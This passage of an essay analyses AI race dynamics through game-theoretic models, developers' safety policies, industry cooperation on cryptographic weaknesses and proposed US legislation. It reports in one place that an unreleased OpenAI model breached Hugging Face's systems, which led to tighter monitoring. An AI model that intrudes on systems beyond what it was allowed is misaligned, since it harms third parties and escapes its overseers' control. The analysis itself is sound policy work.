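In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams with that information can tell when taking a risk would help them win. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but not when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. When μ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

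### What the model leaves out

In this model, safety only slows a team down. In a real market it can also help sell the product, since a bank may refuse to buy an AI agent that sometimes deletes files. The model also has one race and one winner, whereas AI developers release several AI models a year and share the market. A developer that loses one round may lose only some of its customers for a few months, which gives it less reason to take risks with safety.

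The result also depends on who suffers from a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues assume in their 2013 model that a disaster hits every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the developer that ignores safety, which moves faster and avoids the cost of precautions but may bring disaster on itself. That assumption better fits a leak of customers' data, while the 2013 model is closer to an engineered pandemic, which would harm careful developers as much as careless ones.

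Developers can lose any motive for care when a disaster would harm all of them, whoever caused it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. If a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous, a player that waits faces the same catastrophe and also gives up the prize.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this view, arguing that the prize may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer or country that holds back may make its rivals less likely to race, and waiting is less futile than it seems.

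Later work also complicates the finding that ignorance is safest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Endless racing is possible when that risk is low but not when it is high. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

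The two findings are compatible. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and make no agreements, so they can use what they know only to decide when to gamble. Firms that meet repeatedly can agree to slow down, but each needs to see that the other is keeping the agreement. Armstrong and colleagues similarly warned in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Openness is therefore more likely to help when developers have an agreement and can use the shared information to check compliance.

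### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Published safety policies are stronger evidence than leaks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which governs its safeguards against severe harm. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

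The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but that is not evidence that it has lowered any. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, so outsiders could detect one more easily than a quiet cut in testing time. The clause could also influence rivals even if OpenAI never uses it, because a competitor gains less by dropping its safeguards if it expects OpenAI to follow.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced a rewrite in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had also found that another of its models, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at hacking. The reasons OpenAI gave therefore concerned its own models, not a rival's.

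Anthropic has gone further and given up a commitment to pause development. The first version of its policy required a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor quotes one executive explaining that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

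The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates two sets of precautions. Anthropic expects to carry out the first whatever its rivals do. The second is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic makes commitments aimed at these only for cases where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

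Here Anthropic itself names competition as the cause, which is stronger evidence than timing alone. Competition may not be the only cause, because Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Giving up the pledge to pause does not mean Anthropic has weakened the safeguards on any particular model, and in the same policy it promises to maintain or improve its protections against misuse for biological weapons.

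The race model gives some reason to think that a safety commitment by one developer can be useful. Suppose that, in the example with two ignorant teams, one binds itself to a safety level of 0.9 and the other knows it. The second team's best choice is then about 0.75, because it no longer has to be so reckless to win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The bound team wins only 36% of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because disaster is now less likely whichever team wins.

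Anthropic's argument depends on two possibilities that this example leaves out. Rivals may differ in how much they care about safety, and a developer that falls behind may lose the ability to do useful safety research. The example also assumes that the promise is credible, but a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it chooses.

### What developers lose by being careless

Established developers have customers, staff and a reputation to protect. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring and tighter security for its research systems. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra the company's first model to reach the critical threshold, which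 requires stronger safeguards.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. If that applied to all of a six-month project and OpenAI had no spare computers, the project would take about five weeks longer. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon of a rival's models would grow by about 26% in that time.

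OpenAI thus accepted a competitive disadvantage, but it did so after a public breach, when customers and officials were watching closely. The episode shows that an accident can make a developer more careful. It is weaker evidence of whether competition leaves developers room to be as careful before one happens.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible where good researchers are scarce. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but a chief executive has an obvious interest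 in saying so.

Other evidence suggests that commercial interests still strongly influence AI developers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft law that Anthropic circulated to legislators as much weaker than a bill already under discussion. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that OpenAI fired three employees in October. One of them, giving one side of a dispute, said they believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

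AI developers now have more money at stake, both if they launch too early and if they fall behind a rival. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A safety scandal that took 2% off that value would cost shareholders $26 billion, probably more than the company could earn by launching a few weeks early. But news that a rival had pulled ahead could also lower the share price by 2%.

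### Cooperation over broken cryptography

In December 2026, two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

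Either company could have sought attention by publishing first, and neither did. Cooperation was unusually easy in this case, though, because secrecy lost them few sales, both rely on the cryptography themselves, and the government was closely involved. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies agreed on how to handle a discovery, which is much easier than agreeing to delay a product or slow their research.

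In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Whitesides's office. The race model would predict this of people who would prefer everyone to slow down but think they would lose too much by doing so alone. However, signing a statement is easier than delaying a launch, so it is weaker evidence of a company's intentions.

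### When a delay widens the margin

A hospital that takes five years to rely on an AI system can learn from accidents elsewhere, and regulators have time to write rules. But slow adoption doesn't protect the hospital from a criminal who uses the same model to break into its computers. The margin for safety against that kind of misuse depends on when attackers get the model and whether defenders are ready.

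Suppose defenders need six months with a new model to find and fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit. Attackers can use the model as soon as it is public, and after 12 months they will have an equally capable one from another source.

| Release plan | Defenders finish | Attackers get access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in month 0 | Month 6 | Month 0 | 6 months of exposure |
| Everyone in month 8 | Month 14 | Month 8 | 6 months of exposure |
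| Everyone in month 14 | Month 20 | Month 12 | 8 months of exposure |
| Defenders in month 0, everyone in month 8 | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months to spare |

An eight-month delay helps if defenders get the model at the start, but it has no benefit if they have to wait as well. A longer delay that also applies to defenders does harm because it holds back a protective use of AI. The companies' handling of the cryptographic weaknesses resembles the last row of the table, because organisations can start moving to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, before the methods become public.

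Delaying releases can also hide how capable AI has become. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that releases each model two months after finishing it has an internal model with a time horizon about 1.5 times as long by the release date. If it waits eight months, the internal model's time horizon is about 4.7 times as long. Regulators who judge the risk from public models would then be further out of date. The cryptographic weaknesses were found using unreleased models, so delaying deployment would not have prevented their discovery.

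A company can also use an unreleased model to develop the next one. Slower deployment does little to limit this, except by reducing the revenue that pays for research. Controlling the pace of development is a different measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers within a jurisdiction build AI above a given level of capability.

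The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models 18 months in which AI increasingly automates its own development, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if a lab goes at full speed. In that scenario, the risk rises from about 0.5% per month at the start to a rate at the end that would reach about 70% if it lasted a month. These figures are assumptions. If risk does rise that steeply, a month of extra safety work is worth far more near the end than near the beginning, but a developer that has already used up its lead may be unable to spare the time.

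### How three American bills would change the incentives

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

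The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In the race model, this works like a minimum safety level. If both teams in the two-team example had to keep safety at 0.9, neither would lose ground to the other, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. In practice, the effect would depend on how well the independent organisations doing the checks could tell a careful developer from one that had only learned to pass. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it might change behaviour less than its wording suggests.

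The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. That would address capabilities that grow unseen inside a company, which a rule on public releases would miss. The regulator could also require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep to them. If the limits applied to every leading developer, each could slow down without fearing that the others would pull ahead.

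The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a shortcut earns a company $200 million and adds a 1% chance of $50 billion in harm to others. Without liability, the company gains from the shortcut. With full liability, its expected cost is $500 million, so it does better to avoid the shortcut. But if the company can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, the expected cost falls to $100 million and the shortcut is profitable again. Liability therefore deters moderate harms well but catastrophes only weakly.

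The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and has no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, since revised, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Trahan's office (2026). By that month, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $270 million a day, so a single $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision about when to launch. The reports might matter more, because customers and insurers could use them to compare developers. They could also show rivals how close the race is, which can increase the danger in the 2013 model. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that danger.

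Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Developers might also hurry to release models before the rules took effect. The White House has set a much earlier deadline, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

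American law would not bind every developer. In the two-team example, if only one team had to keep safety at 0.9, the chance of disaster would be about 20%. That is twice the chance if the rule applied to both teams, but well below the 50% with no rule. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American development would also slow Chinese companies, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. The benefit would be smaller if Chinese developers could make most of that progress on their own.
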